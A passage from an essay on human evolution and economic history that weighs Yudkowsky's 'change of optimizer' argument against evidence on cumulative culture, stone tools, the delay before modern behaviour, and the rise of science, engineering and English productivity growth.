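Humans had supplied the solution in both experiments. The animals could copy a solution they could not invent themselves, but they did not develop it step by step or improve it afterwards.

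Other animals improve their traditions, but the results may be simple enough for one individual to discover. Reindl and colleagues mention Japanese macaques whose ways of washing food became more efficient over 60 years, and pigeons whose flight routes improved as new birds joined. Simulated travellers with no sophisticated thought or communication show improvements like the pigeons' (*Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*). Whether these cases count as cumulative culture depends on the definition. Some researchers require only that a tradition improves over repeated rounds of learning, while others also require a result that no individual could reach alone. There is still little evidence that cumulative culture in the second sense exists outside humans.

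In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal culture and with other kinds of inheritance outside the DNA sequence, such as chemical marks that change how genes work. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human success. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time.

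Morgan and Feldman think human culture is special because it is open-ended. Animal traditions affect a few activities, such as feeding and courtship (The Conversation, *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*), while human culture keeps extending to new ones. Morgan and Feldman connect this to the human ability to imagine and communicate an unlimited number of possibilities, including long plans that contain smaller ones.

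The fidelity models leave out open-endedness, though the term partly describes what needs explaining. A whale could copy a song perfectly and still have no way to pass on a plan for a boat. Language can convey such a plan because a limited set of words can form an unlimited number of sentences, much as four bases can form an unlimited number of genes. Accurate copying still matters, since a complex plan is of little use to later generations if they cannot remember it.

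### When toolmaking became cumulative

Early stone tools show how long a skill can last without leading to much else. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make tools. Yet Morgan and colleagues describe more than 700,000 years, or about 30,000 generations, in which the tools hardly changed. Perhaps hominins copied each other well enough to preserve basic flaking but not refinements to it. Or flaking may have been so easy to reinvent that the skill did not depend on copying, which would also leave no gap.

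Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault looked for when toolmaking went beyond what hominins could have managed without cumulative culture. They counted the steps in 62 stone toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, covering the last 3.3 million years, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*. For comparison, they looked at tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, stones flaked by inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random, which took between one and six steps.

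Until about 1.8 million years ago, hominin toolmaking took two to four steps, within that range. Over the next 1.2 million years it took four to seven, so some tools slightly exceeded it. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took five to 18 steps after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around then, possibly before Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Regular use of fire and log structures cut with handled tools appear in the same broad period.

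The date comes from stone tools, which survive far better than wood, fibre or knowledge of plants, so cumulative culture may have begun earlier in skills that left no trace. The number of steps also measures progress imperfectly, because a better tool can be simpler to make. The highest figure covers everything after 600,000 years ago, so it can't be used to tell how abruptly the rise began. Still, the maximum rose by three steps in 1.2 million years and then by 11 in the next 600,000, which is consistent with progress speeding up once people could build on earlier techniques.

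### A second inheritance and a changed brain

Hominin brains had been growing for more than two million years before the number of steps in toolmaking rose rapidly, and they kept growing afterwards. These dates don't show a simple order between better brains and better copying. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes simulations in which brains and copying improve each other, but the process is hard to start. When most individuals at first learned by themselves, culture began to accumulate only if copying was almost perfect, whereas an accuracy of about 85% was enough under a wide range of conditions when social learning was already common. A species that already copied a little would therefore have had a much better chance of developing cumulative culture.

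The evidence favours a change in both human brains and the search for useful variants. Humans inherited a brain that had become unusually good at learning from others, and probably at handling long sequences of actions and ideas. With cumulative culture, a useful discovery could also pass between unrelated people within days, without genes having to spread first. People could combine skills from many sources and choose whom to copy. Because culture changed how variants arise, how they are copied and what selection acts on, it is a stronger example of a change of optimizer than the learning of a single animal.

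Culture can also change, to some extent, how it is passed on. Words, counting systems and teaching methods are cultural products that affect how well people pass on everything else. But culture does not change the brain's basic capacity to learn, and every child still has to start from the beginning. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* argues that this limits how much culture can accumulate, because the more a society knows, the longer each new generation must spend learning before it can add anything.

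## The gap between modern anatomy and modern behaviour

Yudkowsky's argument implies that progress should have sped up once people had brains that thought in a new way, since that would be a change of optimizer. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, but art, ornaments and elaborate tools became common only within the last 100,000 years, and in many regions only within the last 50,000. Archaeologists call such finds, along with long-distance exchange, behavioural modernity, and once took them as signs of a fully modern mind. Either the mind was already modern 300,000 years ago and something else delayed its effects, or the age of the skulls is a poor guide to when the optimizer changed.

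### When skulls became modern

Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017) described the oldest of these fossils in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin of Homo sapiens*. They dated the site to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000, using thermoluminescence, which measures the energy stone has stored since fire last heated it. The faces, jaws and teeth resemble those of modern humans, but the braincases are more primitive. Researchers had previously dated modern anatomy to between 160,000 and 200,000 years ago, so the find lengthened the gap by more than 100,000 years.

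Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, scanned 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils of different ages and made virtual casts of the inside of each braincase. The brains at Jebel Irhoud were already as large as those of people today, at around 1,400 millilitres, but they were long, and the round modern shape developed gradually. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), only fossils younger than 35,000 years are as round as living people's skulls, and the modern shape was complete some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Much of the change came from bulging in the parietal area, which is involved in planning, memory and tool use, and in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and contributes to language.

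If these changes affected how people thought, much of the gap disappears, because the brain was still changing while modern behaviour emerged. Hublin sees a parallel between the two developments. However, a cast records a brain's outer surface but not its wiring, and 20 fossils over 300,000 years average only one per 15,000 years.

### Which markers count

The length of the gap also depends on which behaviour marks its end. Each gap in the table below starts at Jebel Irhoud. *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) gives the dates for the first scattered markers and the two full sets. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates for routine symbolic behaviour and the engraved ochre, and *Earliest known rock art from Indonesia* (Nature Asia, 2026)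 gives the date for rock art.

| Marker | Years ago | Years after Jebel Irhoud |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Stone Age tools, found with the fossils | 315,000 | 0 |
| Possible first scattered markers in Africa | 160,000 | 155,000 |
| Symbolic behaviour becomes routine | 100,000 | 215,000 |
| Engraved ochre, a mineral pigment, at Blombos Cave in South Africa | 77,000 | 238,000 |
| Oldest known rock art, in Indonesia | At least 67,800 | At most 247,200 |
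| Full set of markers in Europe and western Asia | 45,000 | 270,000 |
| Full set of markers in northern Asia | 22,000 | 293,000 |

If the new toolmaking of the Middle Stone Age counts as modern behaviour, there is no gap. *The acheulean handaxe* reports that culture changed much faster after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. Yudkowsky's argument predicts a faster pace of change rather than any particular invention, so this acceleration is more relevant to it than the date of the first bead. The measure in the last row would make people in northern Asia modern 23,000 years later than Europeans, which is hard to explain by a difference in their brains.

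The Indonesian rock art is a hand stencil on the island of Muna, off Sulawesi, made by pressing a hand against the cave wall and blowing pigment around it. Archaeology's *Mark of the Human* (2026) describes how researchers dated the mineral crust on top of the pigment, using the slow decay of uranium into thorium. The stencil must be older than the crust, so the crust's age is the stencil's minimum age. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia* dates it to 15,000 years before the next-oldest cave art on Sulawesi. An abstract drawing from Blombos Cave is older, at about 73,000 years.

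### A late mutation

The archaeologist Richard Klein argues that the brain changed late. In a 2000 article, excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), he proposed that a useful mutation led to fully modern behaviour about 50,000 years ago and helped modern humans spread across the world. In his view, people before then made less standardized tools that varied little between places or over time, buried their dead simply, and left no clear art and no buildings that archaeologists can still detect. If Klein is right, the acceleration followed soon after a change in the optimizer, the brain.

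But African sites from 70,000 to 90,000 years ago contain engravings, shell ornaments and bone tools. Klein accepts claims of art or other modern behaviour from before 50,000 years ago only if they involve fairly large numbers of patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. This rule guards against misdating objects that have slipped down from younger layers, but it also excludes real behaviour that was rare.

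A mutation 50,000 years ago would also be late for a trait that all living people share. Modern humans spread from Africa into most of the habitable Old World between 90,000 and 40,000 years ago, so the mutation would have had to spread to people who had already left. The formula in the section on brains gives about 1,800 generations for a mutation with a 1% advantage to spread through a well-mixed population of 10,000, or 45,000 years at 25 years per generation. A 10% advantage would cut the time to about 4,600 years, but only if people from southern Africa to Australia were in regular contact.

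Moving the mutation back to 100,000 years ago would solve both problems, but it would not explain a later gap in the African record. *The acheulean handaxe* points out that the African markers largely disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and then return, yet a population that still carried the mutation should have kept its effects. Neanderthals are another difficulty, because *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that their culture also seems to have started changing faster at about the same time as modern humans' culture did.

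Klein (1995) acknowledged that his theory is hard to test because it concerns how the brain was organized, and fossil skulls give little secure evidence about that. They do show the braincase becoming rounder, but gradually, over a much longer period than a single mutation would suggest. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that cultural innovation caused the genetic changes, rather than the reverse. For example, once people depended on speech, selection would favour those who learned it more easily.

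### No revolution in Africa

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the change seemed sudden only because researchers had focused too much on Europe, where modern humans arrived with most of their skills already developed. In Africa, they found evidence of blades, bone tools, specialized hunting, fishing, long-distance trade, pigments and decoration tens of thousands of years earlier. These appeared at different sites and different times, which they took as evidence that Africans had developed modern behaviour gradually and later carried it elsewhere. They traced its first signs to the start of the Middle Stone Age, 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. If the human fossils from that time belong to our species, its anatomy and its new behaviour began together.

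Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reject the package altogether. They reviewed the African finds region by region and found neither a point at which the complete set appears nor a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations appeared in some regions and not others, lasted for different lengths of time, and often led to nothing further. They conclude that people had similar mental abilities throughout but expressed them differently, depending mainly on how large and well connected their populations were. On their account, these populations took many thousands of years to reach the "critical mass" needed for the cultural ratchet.

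The disappearance of markers of modern behaviour after 75,000 years ago fits this uneven picture better than it fits a gradual build-up. But a theory that expects innovations to come and go differently in each region is compatible with almost any set of dates. To test it, archaeologists need to know why an innovation lasted in one place and vanished in another.

### The age of language

Language could have changed the optimizer more than any tool, but it leaves no direct trace in the ground. Miyagawa and colleagues use genetics to estimate the latest date by which it could have evolved. They collected 15 studies of when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from the ancestors of everyone else. Geneticists generally regard this as the earliest split among living humans. The studies that used whole genomes gave a median of about 135,000 years ago, with an uncertainty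 that they put at about 20,000 years either way. People on both sides of the split have language, and their languages are built in strikingly similar ways. If the capacity for language had evolved after the split, some people should lack it or have something quite different. Miyagawa and colleagues conclude that the capacity existed by 135,000 years ago, and suggest that language made symbolic behaviour routine about 35,000 years later.

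The braincase evidence raises a problem for this reasoning. All living populations have round braincases, yet the fossils suggest that the modern shape was not complete until after the split. If the few fossils are representative, either the same change happened separately in different populations or genes kept passing between them. A later mutation affecting language might have spread in the same way. The split is also hard to date, since the lower estimates in the 15 studies range from 53,000 to 178,000 years ago.

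Even if the reasoning holds, 135,000 years ago is only the latest date at which the capacity for language could have evolved. In *On the antiquity of language*, Dediu and Levinson (2013) argue that something like modern speech is about half a million years old and that Neanderthals had it too. If they are right, symbolic behaviour became routine some 400,000 years after speech began, so language alone cannot explain the timing.

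### What Neanderthals did

Neanderthals built ring-shaped structures deep in Bruniquel Cave in France 176,000 years ago, according to *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*. The archaeologists João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico cite pigments, pierced beads and burials as evidence against the idea that a kind of behaviour is unique to *Homo sapiens*, according to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*. Some researchers also credit Neanderthals with rock art in Spain that is about 66,000 years old, according to Hyperallergic's *This Handprint May Be the World's Oldest Rock Art*. That is close to the age of the Indonesian stencil, but both figures are minimum ages, so they don't show which is older.

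It is often unclear who made a cave painting. In 2026 researchers recovered ancient human DNA from cave walls for the first time. *In painted caves, ancient human DNA clings to the walls* (Riddle, 2026) reports that a refined version of the method could help link paintings to their makers.

Miyagawa and colleagues regard the Neanderthal examples as sporadic, and say that such behaviour became normal across the population only in *Homo sapiens*. The difference could be due to ability or to population size. *Greater than the sum of its parts* cites genetic estimates that the effective population of Neanderthals was a third that of modern humans. Effective population is the size of an idealized population with the same genetic diversity, and is usually much smaller than the real number of people. If Neanderthals had similar abilities but were too few to keep their inventions, the relevant mental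 change happened before the two lineages separated, more than half a million years ago on Dediu and Levinson's dating. The wait for modern behaviour would then be far longer than the gap counted from Jebel Irhoud.

### Numbers and contact

Powell, Shennan and Thomas explain the gap without assuming a late change in the brain. They started from Henrich's model, in which a population needs enough learners to maintain a difficult skill, and extended it from one population to many small groups, with people moving between them. In their simulations, each learner first copied a parent, usually imperfectly, and could then learn from someone more skilled. They ran each simulation for 100 generations and measured whether average skill had risen.

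Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference to the level of skill, but more mixing between groups raised it. When one half of the simulated world was ten times as densely settled as the other, the dense half kept a higher level of skill even though people could cross between the two. The result was similar when people in one half travelled ten times as far. Contact helped most with the skills that were hardest to learn.

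Powell and colleagues compared the model with the archaeological record using Europe 45,000 years ago as their standard. Genetic data gave an effective population of 2,905 there, or about one person per 3,000 square kilometres. Sub-Saharan Africa would need an effective population of about 7,900 to match that density. The genetic estimates suggest that it reached this level about 101,000 years ago, not long before many of the African markers appear. The Middle East and North Africa reached the same density about 40,000 years ago, which also fits reasonably well. The fit is worse elsewhere. In southern Asia the model predicts the change 52,000 years ago, but the earliest archaeological evidence they accept is from about 30,000 years ago. In northern and central Asia it predicts 40,000 years ago, but the archaeological date is 22,000.

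Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method overestimated the Asian populations, or that groups there had too little contact. The method also shows no fall in Africa's population when the markers of modern behaviour disappeared, though it may not detect a crash followed by a recovery. The European population used as the standard is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 280 to 15,900.

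Vaesen and colleagues found that a later set of genetic estimates, based on many parts of the genome, fits the model even less well. In those estimates, Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when the markers were appearing there, and Europe's was at a historic low when the full set of markers arrived. They also reviewed eight studies that compared the effect of population size on cultural complexity with that of at least one other factor, such as environmental risk, and only two found that population size mattered. Neither set of genetic estimates is secure, though. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* calls much of what researchers believe about population trends in this period "rather speculative".

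The model assumes that people were already able to invent the skills, and shows that skills can then appear, disappear and return without any change in people's brains. It does not establish that population caused the pattern in Africa. Thomas, one of the model's creators, said that a biological change might still have helped, but that history did not need a "magic spark" (Stone Pages, 2009).

### Climate and lost evidence

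Climate could have affected both population and the value of culture. Conditions in Africa worsened between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, which could have reduced the population, broken up contact between groups and so caused people to lose skills. Some evidence suggests that people had largely abandoned the sites of one advanced South African toolmaking tradition by about 60,000 years ago.

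*Agentic processes in cultural evolution* emphasizes how an unstable climate could have encouraged culture. In the second half of the last ice age, the climate varied more on a timescale of millennia than in any other period measured so far. Genes change too slowly to follow such swings, so people who could learn new ways of living from each other would have had an advantage over other predators. Their numbers could then have grown, which would have brought more innovation. This fits the acceleration after about 50,000 years ago, but not the earlier African markers. A climate explanation therefore has to specify when harsh conditions destroyed culture and when they encouraged it.

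People may also have caused their own setbacks. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, suggest that after 100,000 years ago, better hunting methods let African populations grow until they had killed too much of their prey, and that population and technology then collapsed together. If so, better tools can shrink the population needed to sustain them.

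Some of the gap may exist only because evidence has decayed. People can paint their skin, carve wood and tell stories without leaving anything for archaeologists to find. Stibbard-Hawkes, who studies what hunter-gatherers' belongings can reveal about their minds, quotes the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who thinks it unlikely that people made art in perishable materials but never in bone or stone. This is a fair objection to the idea that art flourished everywhere for 200,000 years without leaving a trace, but a weaker one to the idea that small groups made a few durable objects. Even surviving art can be hard to see. The Indonesian stencil was so faint that researchers had overlooked it in a cave they knew well.

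Decay cannot explain the whole pattern. It should remove more of the older evidence than of the newer, but several kinds of African marker are more common from 75,000 years ago than from 65,000 years ago. Stone tools also survive well, so a long period in which they barely change probably reflects what people were making.

### What a delay means for the argument

The dates count most heavily against Klein's hypothesis of a single late mutation. They don't settle whether people had fully modern minds by 300,000 years ago or whether their brains kept improving after that.

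If the minds were already modern, a better optimizer can exist for a very long time before it has much effect. Yudkowsky's three sources of speed suggest why. A better brain makes the search more efficient, but speed also depends on resources and slope. A few thousand people in scattered groups can try few ideas, and people who know little have few ideas to combine. The better brain then speeds things up only once there are more people, more contact between groups, more accumulated knowledge or a favourable climate. This weakens the premise that everything went faster after the meta level changed, because the same minds could produce beads in one period and almost nothing new in the next.

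If brains, language and culture instead improved together over 200,000 years or more, there was no single jump from which to measure a delay. Each improvement could still have helped the next and greatly increased the pace, but this would not be a clear case of one change to the optimizer starting a new epoch.

A defender of the argument can reply that human culture showed its effects quickly by the standards of natural selection, which takes much longer to build a new organ. The gap between the Jebel Irhoud fossils and routine symbolic behaviour is about 215,000 years, or 8,600 generations. In that time, fewer than five mutations with a 1% advantage could spread through a whole population of 10,000 one after another, though sex would let others spread alongside them. The gap is about 0.04% of the 540 million years since trilobites had complex eyes.

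This is a good reason to think that culture works faster than genes, but the delay was still long by culture's standards. People can pass on a skill in a single generation, and the groups in Powell's simulations could gain or lose skills within 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. The gap is 86 times as long as that. To predict how soon a new optimizer will show its effects, we therefore need to know how fast it works and whether it has the numbers, knowledge and conditions it needs.

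## Farming, writing, science and industry

When people began to farm, more than 11,000 years ago, they already had modern brains and a long history of cumulative culture, so later speedups probably did not come from better brains. Some later developments may have changed how people search for improvements, which would make them changes of optimizer. Others may only have added people and materials to the same kind of search.

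| Development | When | What it added | Change in how people search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming in the Near East | More than 11,000 years ago | Food, people and later specialists | Small at first |
| Writing | About 5,200 years ago | Few new resources | Records that outlast memory |
| Scientific revolution | 16th and 17th centuries | Better instruments | New ways to test and share ideas |
| Sustained economic growth | From about 1800 | Coal power and machines | Invention as a profession |

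Writing appeared about 6,000 years, or 240 generations, after farming. Science came nearly 5,000 years after writing, and sustained economic growth began one to three centuries after that.

### What farming changed

Farming feeds far more people from the same land than hunting and gathering. In Henrich's model of cultural skill, a larger population speeds up improvement even if people learn in exactly the same way. For a fairly simple skill (α seven times β), 1,000 learners improve it by about 0.5β per generation, 100,000 by 5.1β, and 10 million by 9.7β. The first hundredfold increase multiplies the pace by about ten, and the second nearly doubles it. Real farmers gained less, because villagers could copy only people they met.

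Farming also produced a surplus that could support full-time specialists. A potter who makes 1,000 pots a year gets as much practice in one year as a household making five a year gets in 200 years. Specialists can also train apprentices, which improves copying. According to Yudkowsky, though, the first farmers still thought much as their ancestors had.

Farming arguably changed the search itself. Farmers redirected natural selection by replanting seed from some plants and not others. Settled people could also compare harvests from the same field and keep equipment too heavy to carry. But this redirected selection affected only a few species, usually allowed one trial a year, and was probably unintended at first. Farming seems mainly to have increased resources, which made changes to the search possible much later. It did not guarantee those changes, since the Inca ran a farming empire with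 records on knotted cords and no known script.

### A memory outside the brain

Before writing, a skill disappeared when the last person who remembered it died. A written description can survive until someone wants to use the skill again. Suppose a skill has a 10% chance of being lost each generation, so it lasts ten generations on average. If later readers can recover it from a text half the time, the chance of permanent loss falls to 5% and the average doubles to 20 generations. Writing also lets people learn from strangers and check long calculations. It changes how ideas are copied, so it counts as a change of optimizer.

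For most of the history of writing, few people could use it. Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, estimates literacy from the share of adults who could sign their names. In England this share was 6% in 1500, more than 4,500 years after writing was invented, and 53% in 1800. In the Netherlands it rose from 10% to 68% over the same period. Allen credits the rise mainly to towns and trade, which made learning to read worth paying for.

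### What science added

In the 16th and 17th centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). Together with publication, these practices changed how people found good ideas and which ideas survived.

A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. A process with ten settings and two options for each has 1,024 combinations, but if the settings act independently, 11 trials are enough to find the effect of each, with one trial for comparison and one for each change. Someone who changes several things at once may improve the result without learning why, as Derex's students did with their wheels.

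Replication removes mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new ideas are true, and that a test passes 80% of true ideas and 5% of false ones. It passes 80 true ideas and 45 false ones, so 36% of the apparent discoveries are wrong. If other people independently repeat the test on those 125, about 64 true ideas and two false ones remain, so about 3% are wrong. Publication lets strangers repeat the test, and it lets them build on the result without serving an apprenticeship.

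Measurement reveals improvements too small to notice otherwise. Allen reports that steam pumping engines used 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727 and 3 pounds in 1847. Coal use fell by an average of about 2.2% a year, which an engineer who never weighed the coal could easily miss. Measurement could help even without a theory. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2005) describes how people in the 18th century measured and tabulated heat, electrical tension and the properties of materials before they understood them.

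There is therefore a strong case for counting science as a change of optimizer. Like the repair enzymes that affect how organisms evolve, science was produced by the search and then changed how the search worked, but it did so without altering the brain. Eleven thousand years is only about 440 generations, too few for a mutation with a small advantage to spread through a whole population. Selection did change some traits in that time, such as adults' ability to digest milk. But only about eight generations separate 1600 from 1800, and nobody then knew how to redesign a brain on purpose.

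Yudkowsky thinks the brain still contributes far more than the method. He points out that no training in reasoning can turn an arbitrary person into Einstein, whose advantage he attributes to a few minor genetic differences. But someone with Einstein's brain in an early farming village would not have discovered relativity either. The discovery required both the brain and a long record of earlier physics, so the example cannot show which contributed more.

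### When English productivity began to grow

If science sped up progress, the effect should appear in productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour, land and equipment. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, mainly from wages and population, which are among the best-measured quantities over such a long period.

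When land is limited, each extra worker adds less than the last, so a larger population lowers wages unless productivity rises. In the simplest version of their model:

log of real wages = constant − α × log of population + log of productivity

They estimated α from the Black Death, which killed so many people that it probably explains most of the change in wages between 1340 and 1360. This gave a value of 0.7, which means that wages rise by about 62% if the population halves and productivity stays the same. They count any change in wages that population cannot explain as a change in productivity.

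Plagues roughly halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Wages fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. During the 17th century, wages began to exceed what the earlier relation between population and wages predicted.

Bouscasse and colleagues then added equipment and buildings to the model, and finally allowed for the shrinking importance of land. The estimates of productivity growth per decade changed as follows:

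| Model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1810 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and land only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With equipment and buildings | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With land becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The last row contains the preferred estimates. The estimated rate after 1810 falls from 16% to 5% because of coal. Earlier economies got most of their energy from wood, food and fodder, all of which need land. Coal-burning steam engines made the economy less dependent on land, so it could grow faster with a smaller rise in measured productivity.

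Both the simple model and the fuller versions favour 1600 as the date of the change, but that date is uncertain. The simple model gives a 73% probability that the change came before 1680. The researchers chose 1810 in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution, so their results are not independent evidence for that date. Their conclusions also depend on the method. An earlier series by the economist Gregory Clark, which used wages, rents and returns on capital, shows productivity no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th.

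Productivity can rise for a long time before incomes rise much, because a growing population pulls wages back down. These estimates are therefore compatible with the Nobel Prize's account, in which British and Swedish incomes hardly grew between the early 14th and early 18th centuries. From the early 19th century, income per person in both countries grew by about 1.5% a year, enough to double in about 46 years.

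### Theory and practice, or wages and coal

What started modern growth is still disputed. Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, called the timing, location and cause of the Industrial Revolution "unsolved puzzles".

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, received half of the 2025 economics Nobel for an explanation based on knowledge. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, people had plenty of recipes and drawings but few explanations, and those who studied nature rarely worked with those who made things. Inventors therefore wasted effort on perpetual-motion machines, and useful techniques stopped improving. Once people began using theory to improve practice and practice to improve theory, each improvement made others easier to find. For example, understanding how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron helped people make better steel.

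Mokyr also credits Britain's skilled artisans and a society that put up with change. He accepts that 17th-century science had little direct effect on most of the key inventions, but argues that progress would have run into diminishing returns and "fizzled out" without a growing stock of useful knowledge. In his view, the Enlightenment linked science to industry by spreading the belief that people could improve production by studying nature and sharing what they learned.

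Allen's explanation of the Industrial Revolution starts with the prices of labour and coal. In the 18th century, labourers in north-western Europe earned about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence, and coal was very cheap near British mines, so British firms had good reason to replace workers with machines and fuel. The spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, saved labour but cost far more than a spinning wheel. Britain had more than 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had 900 in 1790. Allen calls the Industrial Revolution "primarily an engineering challenge rather than a scientific challenge".

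Even so, his account needs science. Wages had also been high in the late Middle Ages, without producing an industrial revolution. Allen explains the difference partly by the spread of literacy and numeracy, and partly by two lines of scientific work. One led to the steam engine:

1. Galileo suspected that air had weight, because suction pumps could not lift water more than about 30 feet.
2. His secretary Evangelista Torricelli invented the mercury barometer and used it to weigh the atmosphere.
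3. In 1672 Otto von Guericke pumped air out of a cylinder, so that the atmosphere pushed a piston down and lifted a load.
4. In 1675 Denis Papin got rid of the pump by filling the cylinder with steam and letting it condense.
5. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen used this principle in an engine that drained mines.

The other line began in 1656, when the mathematician Christiaan Huygens built a pendulum clock while looking for a way to measure longitude at sea. Better clocks and watches created demand for cheap, accurate gears. Richard Arkwright later hired clockmakers to design the gears for his water-powered spinning machine.

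Mokyr and Allen therefore disagree less than they seem to. People could build only the machines their knowledge allowed, and prices determined which of those were worth developing. Prices alone would explain why inventors searched in a new direction, but not why they got better at searching.

### Artisans and engineers

Cotton is the best evidence against the view that science caused the Industrial Revolution. Ó Gráda (2014), in *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?*, points out that the major breakthroughs in cotton spinning came before steam power, and that many leading inventors were artisans with little formal education. He cites data on 759 less famous people who improved existing inventions, fewer than a quarter of whom had any schooling beyond an apprenticeship. Of the 124 who worked on textiles before 1800, only two became members of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific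 society, compared with 31 of 73 instrument makers. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, likewise attribute much of Britain's lead to craftsmen who could adapt and improve new machines.

Artisans could benefit from science without reading scientific works, so measures of membership and schooling could miss some of its influence. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022) argue in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* that scientists and artisans were never fully separate groups. Mathematics teachers, textbook writers and instrument makers linked the two, and served navigators, surveyors and bookkeepers. The watch and instrument trades gave Britain workers who could build complicated machines. In the 1820s and 1830s, new machine tools made interchangeable parts for textile machinery, using precise measurement methods first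 developed for navigation and astronomy.

Patent records give more direct evidence that the way people invented changed. *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon 2022) examines the occupations of British patent holders. Engineers were almost absent before 1760, but they held about 10% of patents by 1800–10, 20% by the 1840s and just under 30% by the 1860s. They produced more patents per decade than any other group, and their patents were better on several measures. They also worked with more co-inventors and across more kinds of technology. In French patents from 1791 to 1843, engineers were also unusually productive, but their numbers did not rise sharply.

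One engineer described his profession in 1818 as "a mediator between the Philosopher and the working Mechanic". If engineers made their living by combining scientific knowledge with practical design, invention had become a specialized job. Mokyr describes the same change as a shift in invention from an occasional event to a routine part of the economy.

Hanlon followed individual inventors and found that they became more productive once they started calling themselves engineers. This makes it less likely that "engineer" was just a new name for people who would have invented as much anyway, though some may have adopted the title because their inventions were already succeeding. Patents also leave out many inventions. Ó Gráda notes that most of the British goods and processes at the Great Exhibition of 1851 had been developed without patents. Hanlon's figures are good evidence that some people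 changed how they invented, but we cannot tell from them how much of the country's growth this change caused.

### The gap between Newton and industry

Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, nearly 90 years after Bouscasse and colleagues' most likely date for the start of productivity growth. If their date is right, Newtonian science cannot explain that start. They suggest several possible causes: the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the rise of independent farmers, international trade, and printing with the literacy it encouraged. Of these, printing is the clearest change to the search, because it made written ideas much cheaper to copy. The others mainly changed incentives, property or resources.

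The faster growth of the 19th century came more than 120 years after Newton's book. One reply is that a better method should take a long time to show results, because knowledge has to build up first. Suppose craft knowledge grows by 0.2% a year, while scientific knowledge starts at 1% of the size of craft knowledge and grows by 2% a year. Science will add as much new knowledge each year as craft does when scientific knowledge reaches a tenth of the size of craft knowledge. That takes about 128 years, or until 1815 if we count from 1687.

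But the starting share is a guess. The wait is about 39 years if science starts at 5% and about 256 years if it starts at 0.1%, so the reply can fit almost any gap. It is convincing only where we can trace the steps in between, as we can from the discovery that air has weight to Newcomen's engine and then to engines that used a fifteenth as much coal. The link from science to cotton spinning is much harder to trace, and is mostly through gears and skilled workers.

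A gradual build-up should also make growth rise gradually. In the simple model, productivity grew by 3.2% per decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. That fits the prediction, but growing trade could have produced the same pattern, and the differences are small for such uncertain estimates.

The strongest case for science's importance is that growth continued after 1800. Earlier bursts of prosperity, such as those in Venice and the Dutch Republic, had faded, but this one kept going as engineers brought theory and practice together. We can't test whether growth would have stopped without science, but the estimates limit how much science could have contributed. If it caused the entire rise in productivity growth after about 1810, from 2% to 5% per decade, it made productivity grow two and a half times as fast. If it was also solely responsible for freeing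 the economy from its dependence on land, the comparison is between growth of 3% and 16%, or about five times as fast. Its real contribution was probably well below these figures, because high wages, cheap coal and craftsmen with little scientific training also helped.

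## Comparing the speed of genetic, cultural and technical change

An optimizer's speedup depends on how it is measured, even within a single experiment. In Cooper's bacteria, recombination made a useful mutation spread three times as fast but raised the total gain in fitness by at most about a third. Comparing bacteria with the English economy is harder still, because what is changing also differs.

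Researchers have measured the pace of change by growth in numbers or output, by how long a new design takes to replace an old one, by changes in traits, and by bits of information. Each measure leaves out something that matters to Yudkowsky's argument.

### Numbers and output

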